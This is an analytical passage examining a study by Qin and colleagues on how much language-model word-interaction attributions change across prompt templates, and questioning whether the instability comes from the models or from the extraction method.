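About half of the large interactions changed sign when a new template changed the model's answer. Most of the rest kept their sign but more than doubled or fell by more than half. Even when the answer stayed the same, 60% to 80% of the large interactions were unstable in the individual questions that Qin and colleagues examined.

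Qin and colleagues describe a change of sign as the most severe instability, because it can reverse the model's logic. Their example suggests a milder interpretation. An interaction that goes from +0.52 to −0.06 has almost disappeared, and the small remainder happens to be negative. If large interactions vanished under a new template, leaving values with random signs, about half of them would change sign, which is the share Qin and colleagues found.

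Their overall measure of sensitivity has the same weakness. For each interaction it takes the change between two templates and divides it by the average size:

|I₁ − I₂| / ((|I₁| + |I₂|) / 2)

The result is 0 if the interaction doesn't change and 2 if its sign changes, however small the second value is. The average ranged from 1.27 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to 1.75 for Mistral-7B-v0.3. For an interaction that keeps its sign, a value of 1.27 means that the effect under one template is about 4.5 times the effect under the other. Two unrelated values with random signs and exponentially distributed sizes would average 1.5. By this measure, few of the large interactions stayed about the same between templates, even in the most stable of the 50 models.

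Sensitivity increased with the number of words in the interaction. Qin and colleagues compared interactions with up to a third of the words, those with more than a third and up to two thirds, and the rest. Instruction tuning, larger models, worked examples in the prompt and dense architectures (in which every parameter processes every token) were all associated with lower sensitivity, and the difference was greatest in the group with the fewest words. That group includes single words and some sets larger than pairs, so the results don't show how stable pairs are.

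### Unstable models or unstable measurement

Qin and colleagues attribute the changes to the models, and several findings support this. Models with more stable interactions also gave more consistent answers across templates. The effects of model size, tuning and worked examples are plausible, and the main conclusions held for open-ended questions and paraphrased prompts. Random word choice can't have caused the changes, because the scores come from the models' probabilities.

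But the measurement itself could produce much of this pattern. Chen and colleagues found with BERT that the optimiser that divides the score into AND and OR parts can return very different interactions for the same model and sentence. Some of the instability across templates may come from this division. Qin and colleagues varied the threshold for counting an interaction as large and found nearly the same ranking of models, with an average rank correlation of 0.99. So the choice of threshold matters little, but any instability in the extraction would affect the results at every threshold.

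Arithmetic also partly explains the increase with order. Suppose a new template shifts the score of each masked question by a small, independent amount. These shifts accumulate in a Möbius coefficient as random errors do, and their total grows with the number of words in the interaction. Interactions among many words would then look unstable even if the model's response to each masked question had barely changed. The shifts are real changes in the model's output, but they wouldn't mean that the model was using a different rule.

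Both explanations are probably correct to some degree. The models' answers did change in some cases, and problems with the extraction can't explain those changes. The claim that most of a model's inference patterns change while its answer stays the same is much less certain. To support it, one would have to extract the interactions twice under the same template and show that the two results differ less than results from different templates do.

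A simpler check for a single pair is the second difference, which requires neither a division into AND and OR parts nor an optimiser. For "lay" and "eggs", it takes four scores per template, or 20 for all five templates. If the sign still changes between templates, with values well away from zero, then the formatting has changed how the model responds to the two words together.
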